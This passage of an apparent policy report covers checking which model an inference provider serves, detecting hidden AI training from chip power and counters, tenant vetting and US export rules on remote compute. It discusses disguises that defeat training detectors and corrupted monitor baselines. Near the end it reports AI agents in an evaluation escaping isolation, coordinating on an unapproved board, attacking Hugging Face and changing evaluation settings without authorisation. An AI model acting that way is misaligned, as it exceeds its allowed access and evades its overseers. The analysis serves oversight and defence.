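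To check a reply, the verifier feeds the prompt and the finished text through a trusted copy of the model. This takes much less time than writing the reply, because the chip can process all the tokens at once. The verifier then compares the 128 values. Honest runs on different chips and software disagreed substantially on at most 28 of them, and the researchers set the limit at 38. Hidden instructions produced at least 67 disagreements, and different models produced at least 125. The test made no errors in these trials, but the researchers chose the limit after seeing much of the same data. They also say the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation is small, so a buyer might need the same type of chip and software as the provider to distinguish them.

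TOPLOC shows that the right model processed the reply, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a small model, run the finished text through the large one and submit the values from that run. The provider would save less than if it never ran the large model, but the buyer would still get the small model's reply.

Karvonen and colleagues' first method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens as well. To pick a token, many systems give each candidate a score, add random noise and take the highest total. Anyone who knows the random number generator's starting value, the seed, can reproduce the noise, so the verifier can work out which token the provider should have chosen. More than 98% of tokens match when both run the right model. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far its total fell below the highest one. A gap of 0.1 could come from rounding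 error, but a gap of 4 is suspicious. The provider sends no extra data, but it has to accept the buyer's seed and disclose how it picks tokens.

The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, but needs less data.

| | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | 128 largest activations every 32 tokens | The reply and its seed | Compressed activations |
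| Verifier recomputes | One pass over prompt and reply | One pass, plus the choice of each token | One pass over prompt and reply |
| Extra data per token | About 8 bytes | None | 0.3 to 7 bytes in typical tests |
| Reply needed to detect a 4-bit copy | A few tokens, with a limit tuned to the model | About 300 tokens | 2 to 4 tokens |
| Main gap | Who wrote the text | Very small changes | Who wrote the text |

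Small changes are harder to detect when the verifier accepts many honest setups. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs on two types of chip, with the work sometimes split across several chips. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR still detected 4-bit rounding and, given several thousand tokens, 8-bit rounding of the cache that holds a conversation's intermediate results. Even with 10,000 tokens, its standard version could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It also missed a simulated bug that made the model pick at random between its two most likely tokens 1% of the time. A version that focuses on the largest errors detected the bug.

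The researchers left one honest setup, the same model run on Hugging Face's software, out of the pool. It differed from the reference about as much as a copy with an 8-bit cache did, so accepting it would have meant also accepting the copy with the rounded cache.

A buyer of an open-weight model can use Token-DiFR without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's replies were close to those of a 16-bit copy, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. The check is also of little use against a provider that treats temperature-zero requests differently from others, and every test in this section is weaker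 against a provider that can recognise it.

### What buyers can detect and at what price

Testing is cheap compared with most customers' bills. API-TAIL costs up to 16 cents in API charges for 200 requests, plus two to eight minutes on a GPU. Once the buyer has prepared the questions, a *KBF* audit costs up to 67 cents (for GPT-6 Astra). Preparing the questions for six expensive models cost $7.07 in total. Checking 10,000 tokens with Token-DiFR should cost a few cents, though the buyer needs a machine that can run the model.

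| What the provider does | Using replies alone | With a seed or activations |
|---|---|---|
| Serves an unrelated or much smaller model on every request | Reliable, for less than $1 | Reliable |
| Does so on 10% of requests | Often detectable for open-weight models; *KBF* needs a larger share for closed ones | Reliable if the buyer checks enough replies |
| Serves the previous release of the same model | Uncertain, especially if mixed with the real one | Probably reliable, but these studies did not test it |
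| Serves a 4-bit copy | Partly detectable with 100 prompts | Reliable within a few hundred tokens |
| Serves an 8-bit copy | Close to chance with 100 prompts | Takes thousands of tokens and a closely matched setup |
| Changes a closed model on the developer's own service | Only as a change from earlier answers | Not available to buyers, who lack the weights |

Tests that use only a service's replies are therefore good enough for the 40% market if degraded service means a different model, but they may not be if it means a 4-bit copy of the right model. Serving a 4-bit copy is among the easiest ways for a provider of open-weight models to save money.

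An 8-bit copy is hard to detect partly because it usually performs about as well as the original, so a buyer who misses it may lose little. The danger is a copy that fails on the buyer's own task, and the buyer can test for that directly without identifying the model. If the faithful service answers 90% of questions correctly, about 50 questions with known answers are enough to detect a fall to 80%, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 30% miss rate. Detecting a fall to 89% would take about 4,300 questions.

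## Telling what a machine is running

A buyer of tokens sees a model's replies but not the machine that produced them. The host has access to the machine but normally doesn't see the tenant's code, data or replies, so it has to work out what the chips are doing from measurements that don't expose them. An inspector who checks a data centre for a regulator has much the same problem, and the firm running the data centre may also want to mislead the inspector.

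### What a host can measure

Billing records show the most computation a tenant can have done, because no cluster can work faster than its chips allow. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 of them can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ in 30 days. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so the bill alone shows that nobody completed a reportable run on that cluster in that month. Heim and colleagues list other signs of very large training runs that hosts can already see: tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant level and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but send little to the internet.

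Identifying smaller jobs requires closer measurement. Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for measures such as power draw and memory use, which software can read every second without slowing the job. A host monitoring a tenant can trust the counters on its own machines. But an inspector who distrusts the host needs either signed evidence from the hardware or separate instruments, such as a probe around a chip's power cable or a meter on the building's supply.

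| Signal | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Which chips the tenant had, and for how long | Gives only a ceiling on the work done |
| Chip counters | Power, temperature, memory use and activity, about once a second | The operator's software reports them |
| Power probe or meter | Changes in current or power, up to millions of readings a second for one chip | Needs physical access; a building meter mixes many jobs together |
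| Network traffic | How much data moves, when, and between which machines | Shows little about work inside one machine |

Power is a poor guide to how much computing took place, because operations vary in how much energy they use. Suppose a tenant declares 100 units of work, and each unit can use anywhere from 1 to 2 joules. A reading of 200 joules could mean 100 units at 2 joules each, or 200 units at 1 joule each, half of them undeclared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this ambiguity on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

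### Why training leaves a different trace

To answer a request, a model passes the text forward through its layers. Training does this too, then works backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as reading it.

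That ratio alone doesn't identify training, because the host doesn't know how much text the chip has processed. A busy chip answering requests can look much like one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running a model without training it, and compared how many calculations the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 35% of cases, the number of calculations per byte was within the range for training. A detector therefore has to look at how the signals change over time.

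On a single chip, the most distinctive moment is the weight update, when power dips briefly because memory speed limits the step and leaves the arithmetic units largely idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a trained model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

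When a large cluster trains a model, its chips calculate together, then exchange results before starting the next step, so the cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a building's power supply and looked for the pattern in five-minute recordings. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false alarm rate. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

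### Recognising training from chip counters

Rahman and Tajdari carried out the broadest test on real chips, recording 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 in which they tried to disguise the training. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

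The researchers read nine counters once a second and cut the recordings into 30-second windows. They reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees, then classified the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and votes on the classification. On runs not used to build it, the forest correctly identified 98.90% of the windows from AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training.

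However, Rahman and Tajdari had trained the forest on other examples of the same disguises. To test it on unfamiliar ones, they grouped the disguises into 20 families and withheld one family at a time from training. Detection stayed above 90% for 15 of the 20. It was lowest, at 43%, for a family designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. After training on examples from that family, the classifier detected them all. The 98.90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new kind of disguise.

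Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new. That is encouraging because large runs matter most to regulators, but the largest machine in the study had eight chips. Measurements from outside the chip may also help. On one desktop computer, where the researchers recorded power at the wall socket, some disguises made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary work. The chip's own counters could not detect this difference.

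In these studies, the people who built the detectors also chose the disguises used to test them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to separate the two jobs. The company will install its monitoring on two eight-chip servers at a government-funded research institute, and the institute's team will try to defeat it. The results will be public whether or not the team succeeds.

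### Comparing a machine with its declared work

An inspector who knows exactly what a machine is supposed to be doing can build a detector without examples of disguised training. The operator declares the permitted work, the inspector records the chip's supply current while it does that work, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different from the recording. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November test of this approach on one H200.

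Kimpson's monitor repeatedly splits the reference recordings at random, using features such as how the current varies. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. The monitor uses a second set of permitted recordings to choose the threshold above which a score is suspicious. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed that threshold.

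The 23.4 hours of recordings included a test day on which Kimpson hid short bursts of training within permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete bursts, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the remaining time, less than half an hour, when the chip was answering requests. With so little data, the true false alarm rate while answering requests could be as high as about six an hour. The experiment also used a single small model, but a commercial host might have to record hundreds of permitted workloads.

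The method depends on honest and complete reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor sounded an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would soon notice. A corrupted reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can accept training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so it appears to be working perfectly.

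An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one trial, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but those used to define normal activity did not. The monitor therefore scored idle time as so unusual that it pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work.

Inspectors can check for a badly calibrated monitor by running some training themselves. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the badly calibrated one flagged only 0.17%. But in another trial, a corrupted monitor still flagged almost all ordinary training while missing the best-hidden kind, so the training inspectors run has to resemble what an operator might hide. Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. With a reference recorded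 in about four minutes, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

### When prohibited work is rare

Suppose a site allows inference but not training, and 1% of its workloads break that rule. Out of 10,000 workloads, 100 are prohibited. If the host checks one 30-second window of each workload, Rahman and Tajdari's rates imply 99 true alarms and 303 false ones, so about 25% of alarms are true. If 0.1% of workloads are prohibited, there are 10 true alarms and 306 false ones, so about 3% are true.

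The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the prohibited work is as well as on the test's accuracy, as does a buyer's belief after a provider passes a test. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of the windows they flagged were training. That is consistent with the 25%, because slightly more than half of the windows in their sample were training, and a real site with that much prohibited work would have little need for a detector.

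The classifier's passes are much more reliable than its alarms. At the 1% site, a workload that passes has about a one in 8,700 chance of being prohibited. A pass is less reliable if offenders use an unfamiliar disguise. With 43% detection, the host would miss 57 of the 100 offenders, and only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

False alarms matter because the host usually responds by asking the tenant for an explanation, and perhaps for code that the tenant pays to keep private. At the 0.1% site, the host would question about 31 honest tenants for every offender. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice. A host can require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more training. For half of the alarms at the 0.1% site to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the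 current figure.

### What longer observation can repair

Most workloads run for much longer than one 30-second window. An hour contains 120 windows, so at a 3.06% false alarm rate, a permitted workload that ran for an hour would have a 98% chance of at least one flag, assuming independent errors. A host that acted on single flags would soon accuse nearly everyone, but it could require several flags instead. The table shows the share of alarms that would be true if the host checked one, two or three windows and raised an alarm only when the classifier flagged all of them.

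| Windows checked, all flagged | True alarms if 1% are prohibited | True alarms if 0.1% are prohibited | Prohibited workloads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97% | 3.3% |

A minute and a half of observation would nearly solve the problem if errors were independent, but they are unlikely to be. A permitted workload that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. If 1% of permitted workloads always look like training, longer observation cannot raise the share of alarms that are true above about 50% at the 1% site, or 9% at the 0.1% site.

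Kimpson found that a classifier built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, including their disguised runs, flagged every window in which the chip was reading prompts before answering them. These were false alarms, since reading prompts is an ordinary part of inference, and a week of recordings would only have produced more of them. Kimpson and colleagues note that lawful bulk jobs, such as evaluating a model on thousands of questions, may also have a regular rhythm like that of training.

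In their simulations, the inspector combines evidence over time. For each five-minute window, the inspector finds *p*, the share of comparison windows from a site without the hidden run that look at least as suspicious, then multiplies a running score by 1/(2√*p*). An alarm is raised when the score passes 1,000. A typical window, with *p* = 0.5, multiplies the score by 0.71, while one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five of those in a row trigger the alarm. If the comparison windows represent the site well, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 0.1% however long the inspector watches.

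Longer monitoring also has limits against hidden training. Against the disguise that worked best in the simulations, this method caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not tend to build up, so watching for longer would not have helped. But disguises usually make training less efficient. They slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and the one that worked best in the simulations required 93% more computing in a small-scale trial.

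### Training and danger

The 25% figure was based on the assumption that all training at the site was prohibited, but most training at an ordinary cloud host is lawful. Suppose 30% of workloads are training, and 1% of all workloads are training without a required licence. Out of 10,000 workloads, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 3,180, of which 99, or about 3%, would be unlicensed training. A perfect training detector would flag 3,000, of which 100 would be unlicensed, which is also about 3%. A more accurate detector would barely help this host, because licensed and unlicensed training can look the same.

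A training detector would normally miss a firm that serves a stolen or unlicensed model, because serving a model is ordinary inference. Regulators may also want to know what data a model was trained on, or whether it passed a safety evaluation. Heim and colleagues concluded that hosts cannot currently check such details without reading the customer's code or data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that even the total amount of computing that went into a model, or the split between training and inference, reveals little about whether a developer has followed the rules.

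Kimpson's monitor checks only whether a chip's work matches what the operator declared, not whether the work is dangerous. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so produced no trained model. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the absence of one shows at most that the operator is doing what it declared. Someone still has to decide whether the declared work is acceptable.

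*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash, a short code derived from the data, for all network traffic entering or leaving a data centre. An inspector keeps the hashes but cannot read the data from them. Later, the inspector can pick records at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. Others would still have to judge whether the work behind the records is lawful.

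Finer measurements might reveal which model is running, but they would also expose more of what tenants want to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered a model's design and weights from physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal activity. An inspector with instruments that precise could copy the model as well as identify it.

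## Screening out unsafe or unauthorised deployments

A host might have little reason to stop an unsafe deployment even if it knew exactly what the tenant was running, because the deployment may benefit them both while harming people outside the deal. Degraded service, by contrast, harms the buyer, who can stop paying after finding out.

Suppose a tenant wants to run a fraud operation on rented chips. The tenant would gain $50,000, the host would earn $10,000, and the victims would lose $200,000. The deal goes ahead because both parties want it, leaving people as a whole $140,000 worse off. Better information wouldn't change this, since neither party has deceived the other. The market failure here is too much trade, whereas in the 40% market hidden quality prevented trades that would have left people better off.

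Hosts can be expected to screen for harms they would suffer themselves, and to do much less about harms to outsiders, which economists call externalities. They check for stolen cards without any law telling them to, because payment fraud harms them directly. They have less reason to check whether a tenant is serving a stolen model, since that harms the model's owner, who may have no dealings with the host.

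### The case for making hosts screen

A good test of token quality can pay for itself because buyers will pay more to a provider that passes, but vetting tenants brings the host no such reward. Honest tenants have to produce documents and wait, and dishonest ones rent elsewhere. This puts a host that vets voluntarily at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, which is the main argument for legally requiring all hosts to vet. The disadvantage shrinks during a chip shortage, because a host that turns one tenant away can soon rent the chips to another.

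Giving hosts the duty is also practical because the most capable models need tens of thousands of chips, and few firms can supply that many. In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for these firms. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would log who used how much computing power, so that investigators could trace an incident to a customer. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of the claims customers make about their work. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules.

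The proposal borrows from airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some, and from banks, which keep records and act against illicit transfers. The comparison with banks is close, because a bank can also profit from a customer who harms outsiders. But a host sees much less of what its tenants do than a bank, which sees the amount and destination of each payment. That makes verification, on which enforcement depends, the weakest of the four roles.

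### Sorting tenants with two contracts

A host that can't tell which tenants are dangerous may be able to offer a choice of terms that leads tenants to reveal it. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz developed this idea in a 1976 paper on insurance. An insurer often can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones, but it can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. High-risk customers buy full cover because they expect to claim, while low-risk customers accept partial cover because full cover is poor value for them. The insurer can then infer each customer's risk from the cover they choose.

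A host could offer a capped tier, with few chips and no vetting, and a full tier open only to tenants who pass vetting. Suppose any tenant would gain $40,000 from the capped tier and $100,000 from the full tier over the length of a contract, after paying rent. Vetting costs a legitimate tenant $10,000 in staff time and delay, but it costs an illicit tenant $70,000 to invent a business, forge records and pay people to pose as its directors. The table shows each tenant's net gain in thousands of dollars.

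| Tenant | Capped tier | Full tier after vetting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 40 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Full |
| Illicit | 40 | 100 − 70 = 30 | Capped |
| Illicit, using a front company | 40 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Full |

In the first two rows, legitimate and illicit tenants choose different tiers, even though the host never catches anyone. The full tier is worth 60 more than the capped one, so only legitimate tenants choose it if vetting costs them less than 60 and costs illicit tenants more. A front company, which hides who is behind an order, cuts the illicit tenant's cost to 50. Both kinds of tenant then choose the full tier, and the host learns nothing from a tenant passing vetting. A front company can also be reused, so if most of the 50 is spent setting it up, passing vetting for the next contract costs the illicit tenant much less.

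The host could respond with stricter vetting. If that raised everyone's costs by half, a legitimate tenant would pay 15 and an illicit one with a front company 75, and the two would again choose different tiers. The host could instead make the capped tier more generous. If that tier were worth 55, the full tier would add only 45, which is less than the 50 that a front company costs. Legitimate tenants would still take the full tier and would pay 10 rather than 15, but illicit ones would get more computing power without any checks.

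Separation moves illicit tenants to the capped tier rather than removing them, so it helps only if they can do less damage there. A cap might prevent someone from training a large model, but it would hardly affect a fraudster who needs a small one. Tenants can also open several accounts. Two capped accounts would be worth up to 80 to an illicit tenant, more than the full tier with a front company. To prevent this, the host needs some way to tell that the accounts belong to the same customer, so even the capped tier can't be completely anonymous.

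The example also assumes that every tenant values the full tier equally. A government-backed illicit tenant might value the tier at 150 and would then pay the original 70 for vetting. Vetting works best against tenants with little to gain, who may not be the ones able to do the most harm.

Insurers have a reason to design such contracts because they pay the claims of customers they misjudge. Hosts mostly don't pay for the harm their tenants do, so a host acting only in its own interest would offer everyone the full tier without vetting.

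### The price honest tenants pay

Suppose 1,000 tenants want the full tier and ten of them are illicit. Vetting costs the 990 legitimate tenants $9.9 million in total and moves the other ten to the capped tier. Vetting is worthwhile if each of the ten would have done at least about $1 million more damage with the full tier. If only one tenant in 1,000 were illicit, that tenant would have to do about $10 million more damage. Vetting everyone is therefore hard to justify as a defence against petty fraud, but easier to justify against a major cyberattack.

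A regulator can reduce the total cost of screening by vetting only the largest customers. Heim and colleagues had in mind workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, for which $10,000 of paperwork is trivial. This approach works when larger workloads are more dangerous, but it does little to stop a small tenant from running a stolen model on one server.

Screening also reduces customers' privacy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have made American hosts identify their foreign customers. (KYC stands for "know your customer", a term from banking.) Before opening an account, the host would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer used the service, with the date and time of each use. It would keep these records for at least two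 years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

The proposed checks would have applied only to foreign customers, but a host would have had to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign. The checks would also have covered anyone who exercised substantial control over a customer or owned at least 25% of it. If five nominees each owned 20%, none would reach the ownership threshold, and the host would have to work out who controlled the customer, which a determined customer could probably make difficult.

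None of these records contains a tenant's code or data, so identity checks do not expose trade secrets. They do, however, create a large store of personal information that thieves or governments might want. Foreign public bodies could be especially reluctant to appear in an American company's files. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight might affect American hosts' ability to sell to these bodies.

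Screening can also favour large hosts. A compliance team costing $2 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a host with $2 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $20 million. SemiAnalysis counted 323 GPU clouds, and many of the smaller ones would struggle to afford that. Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition, because their rules would apply only to hosts able to support very large AI workloads. That seems right for hosts that stay small, but one that wanted to grow would face the whole cost when it reached the threshold.

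### Moving to a lax host

Tenants who dislike vetting can go to a host that doesn't do it. Suppose a foreign host offers the full tier without checks, but moving there costs a tenant *m* thousand dollars in delays, slower connections and legal risk. A legitimate tenant gets 90 at home and 100 − *m* abroad, so it moves only if *m* is below 10. An illicit tenant without a front company gets 40 at home, so it moves if *m* is below 60. If *m* is between 10 and 60, those illicit tenants leave and the legitimate ones stay.

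If one country introduced vetting, almost all of its hosts' customers would be legitimate. Harm to outsiders might not fall at all, because the customers they turned away would do the same work elsewhere, perhaps where investigators have less access to records. A regulator who counted only domestic violations would wrongly conclude that vetting had reduced harm.

The problem is less serious when moving costs more. At *m* = 20, an illicit tenant still gets 80 abroad, so vetting reduces its gain by a fifth. At *m* = 70, it stays at home and uses the capped tier. Work that needs thousands of closely connected chips is harder to move than work that fits on one server, particularly in a shortage. This is another reason to expect screening to work better on large training runs than on small deployments.

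A tenant rejected by one host can also apply to another in the same country, just as a seller who fails one buyer's private test can try another buyer. Hosts could make this harder by sharing what they know. A bill before the US Congress, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS. But a voluntary report takes the host's time and may lose it a customer, while most of the benefit goes to others, which is also why voluntary vetting is rare.

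Heim and colleagues concluded that many countries would need to adopt their scheme. One country could instead attach conditions to something that lax hosts need, as the United States has tried to do with chips.

### American law on remote access

For years, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

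| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal | US hosts would verify foreign customers | Proposed January 2024; still not final in March 2025 |
| Export rule for H200-class chips | Exporters to China must certify customer checks | Took effect 15 January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce could regulate remote use directly | Passed the House 12 January 2026; in a Senate committee in August |
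| Cloud Security Act | Hosts could report suspected misuse | Introduced 26 June 2026 |
| Rule on remote access | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve certain customers on a large scale | Took effect 19 November 2026; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

The customer-identification proposal was meant to carry out two executive orders, 13984 and the since-revoked 14110. Under the proposal, as in the two-tier example, a host could let a customer use an account with restricted permissions while checks were under way.

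In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for American firms exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Applicants must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list intended remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. They must also confirm that the buyer won't pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

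The rule has much stricter checks for chips than for remote users. An independent American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' speed and memory. For remote users, the exporter relies largely on what the buyer discloses. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, and a false one can lead to prosecution. But an exporter can pass on a buyer's false list of users in good faith, and the users may change every week after the chips have been tested and exported.

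The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would take a more direct approach by letting the Commerce Department control remote access as well as exports. The definition of remote access covers foreign persons who use an American-controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not require the department to use this power, or require hosts to check anyone.

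Supporters argue that renting a chip can be as dangerous as owning one. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record (2026), Representative Huizenga of Michigan said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". But a host can cut off a tenant who turns out to be dangerous, while an exporter can't easily take back a chip. This is a reason to check renters continuously instead of banning them, if hosts are willing to do the checking.

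The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), had already gone to the Senate Banking Committee in December. The House bill went to the same committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. Both bills will lapse if they haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

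The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A licence is also required if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

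The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16-bit precision an H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. These companies can rent up to that amount before the new licence requirement applies.

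The cap restricts training much more than deployment. Even at constant top speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to reach Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The same chips could run about 90 copies of Llama-3.1-405B at 8 bits per weight.

This form of compute accounting is simpler than counting the operations each tenant performs, because the limit depends on how many chips these customers can use, which the host knows from its billing records. The bureau also tried to stop customers from combining several capped accounts. Data centres count together if they are networked to share work as one system, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs qualify. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators might still stay below the limit at every one. It would have trouble training a single model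 across all those chips, but could easily use them to serve a model.

An exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is harder to police. A host can't tell from the bill whether a customer is running a recommender system. Customers who want more than 750 chips have a reason to describe their work as recommendation, and hosts who want the business have little reason to doubt them.

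Much also depends on what a seller or host "knows". American export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and allows that awareness to be inferred when someone deliberately avoids the facts. Without that provision, a host's safest policy would be never to ask questions. Earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security advised exporters to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company does not or cannot affirm that its users aren't based in China. Honest companies with poor records may be unable to give that assurance, and some dishonest ones may decline to, but bolder ones will give it falsely.

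To discourage moves to lax countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that meet reporting conditions. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. In the example, these measures raise *m*, because a host that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of chips. The measures will have less effect if hosts can buy equally good chips from someone else.

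The controls would have two limits even if everyone complied. They sort customers by where they are headquartered rather than by what they do, so a host may need a licence to serve a Chinese company with harmless plans but not a malicious American one. The new requirement also applies only when a chip is exported, or when it changes hands or is put to a new use abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a data centre inside the United States that rents to the same Chinese company. The 2024 proposal would have made that host identify its customer.

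### Tenants who do not know

Vetting and tiered contracts rely on what tenants know about themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An investigation that the evaluator METR published in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings. OpenAI's management had not authorised any of this.

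A host that had vetted OpenAI would have found a real company with real accounts and a truthful description of its plans. In the two-tier example, OpenAI would have paid the legitimate tenant's cost of 10 and taken the full tier. Stricter vetting would have raised that cost without changing the choice, because OpenAI had no bad intention to conceal. Licensing based on headquarters location would also have failed to detect the problem.

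Large developers also run some of their own hardware, which makes them both host and tenant and leaves nobody outside the company responsible for screening. Heim and colleagues argued that a developer should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal. But requiring a company to check its own identity would achieve nothing, so the rules would have to cover what its systems do.

A host could hold a workload to its declared limits. If a tenant says that a job should have no internet access, the host can block outside connections, or raise an alarm when it sees one, without reading any code. Neither party would need to know in advance which agents would misbehave. Enforcing the limits is harder when the job legitimately needs some access, because the host would then have to tell permitted connections from harmful ones.

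Liability could give the tenant a reason to find out more. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $5 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million accident from 10% to 2%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $16 million of expected harm. But a developer that expected to pay only a quarter of the damage would skip it, because it would save only $4 million in expected damages. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would take the precaution even with no regulator watching.

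On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Foreseeability also matters for deterrence, because the threat of damages can push a developer to guard against accidents it could have predicted but does much less to prevent those nobody had thought of.

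## Attestation by hardware and proof by cryptography

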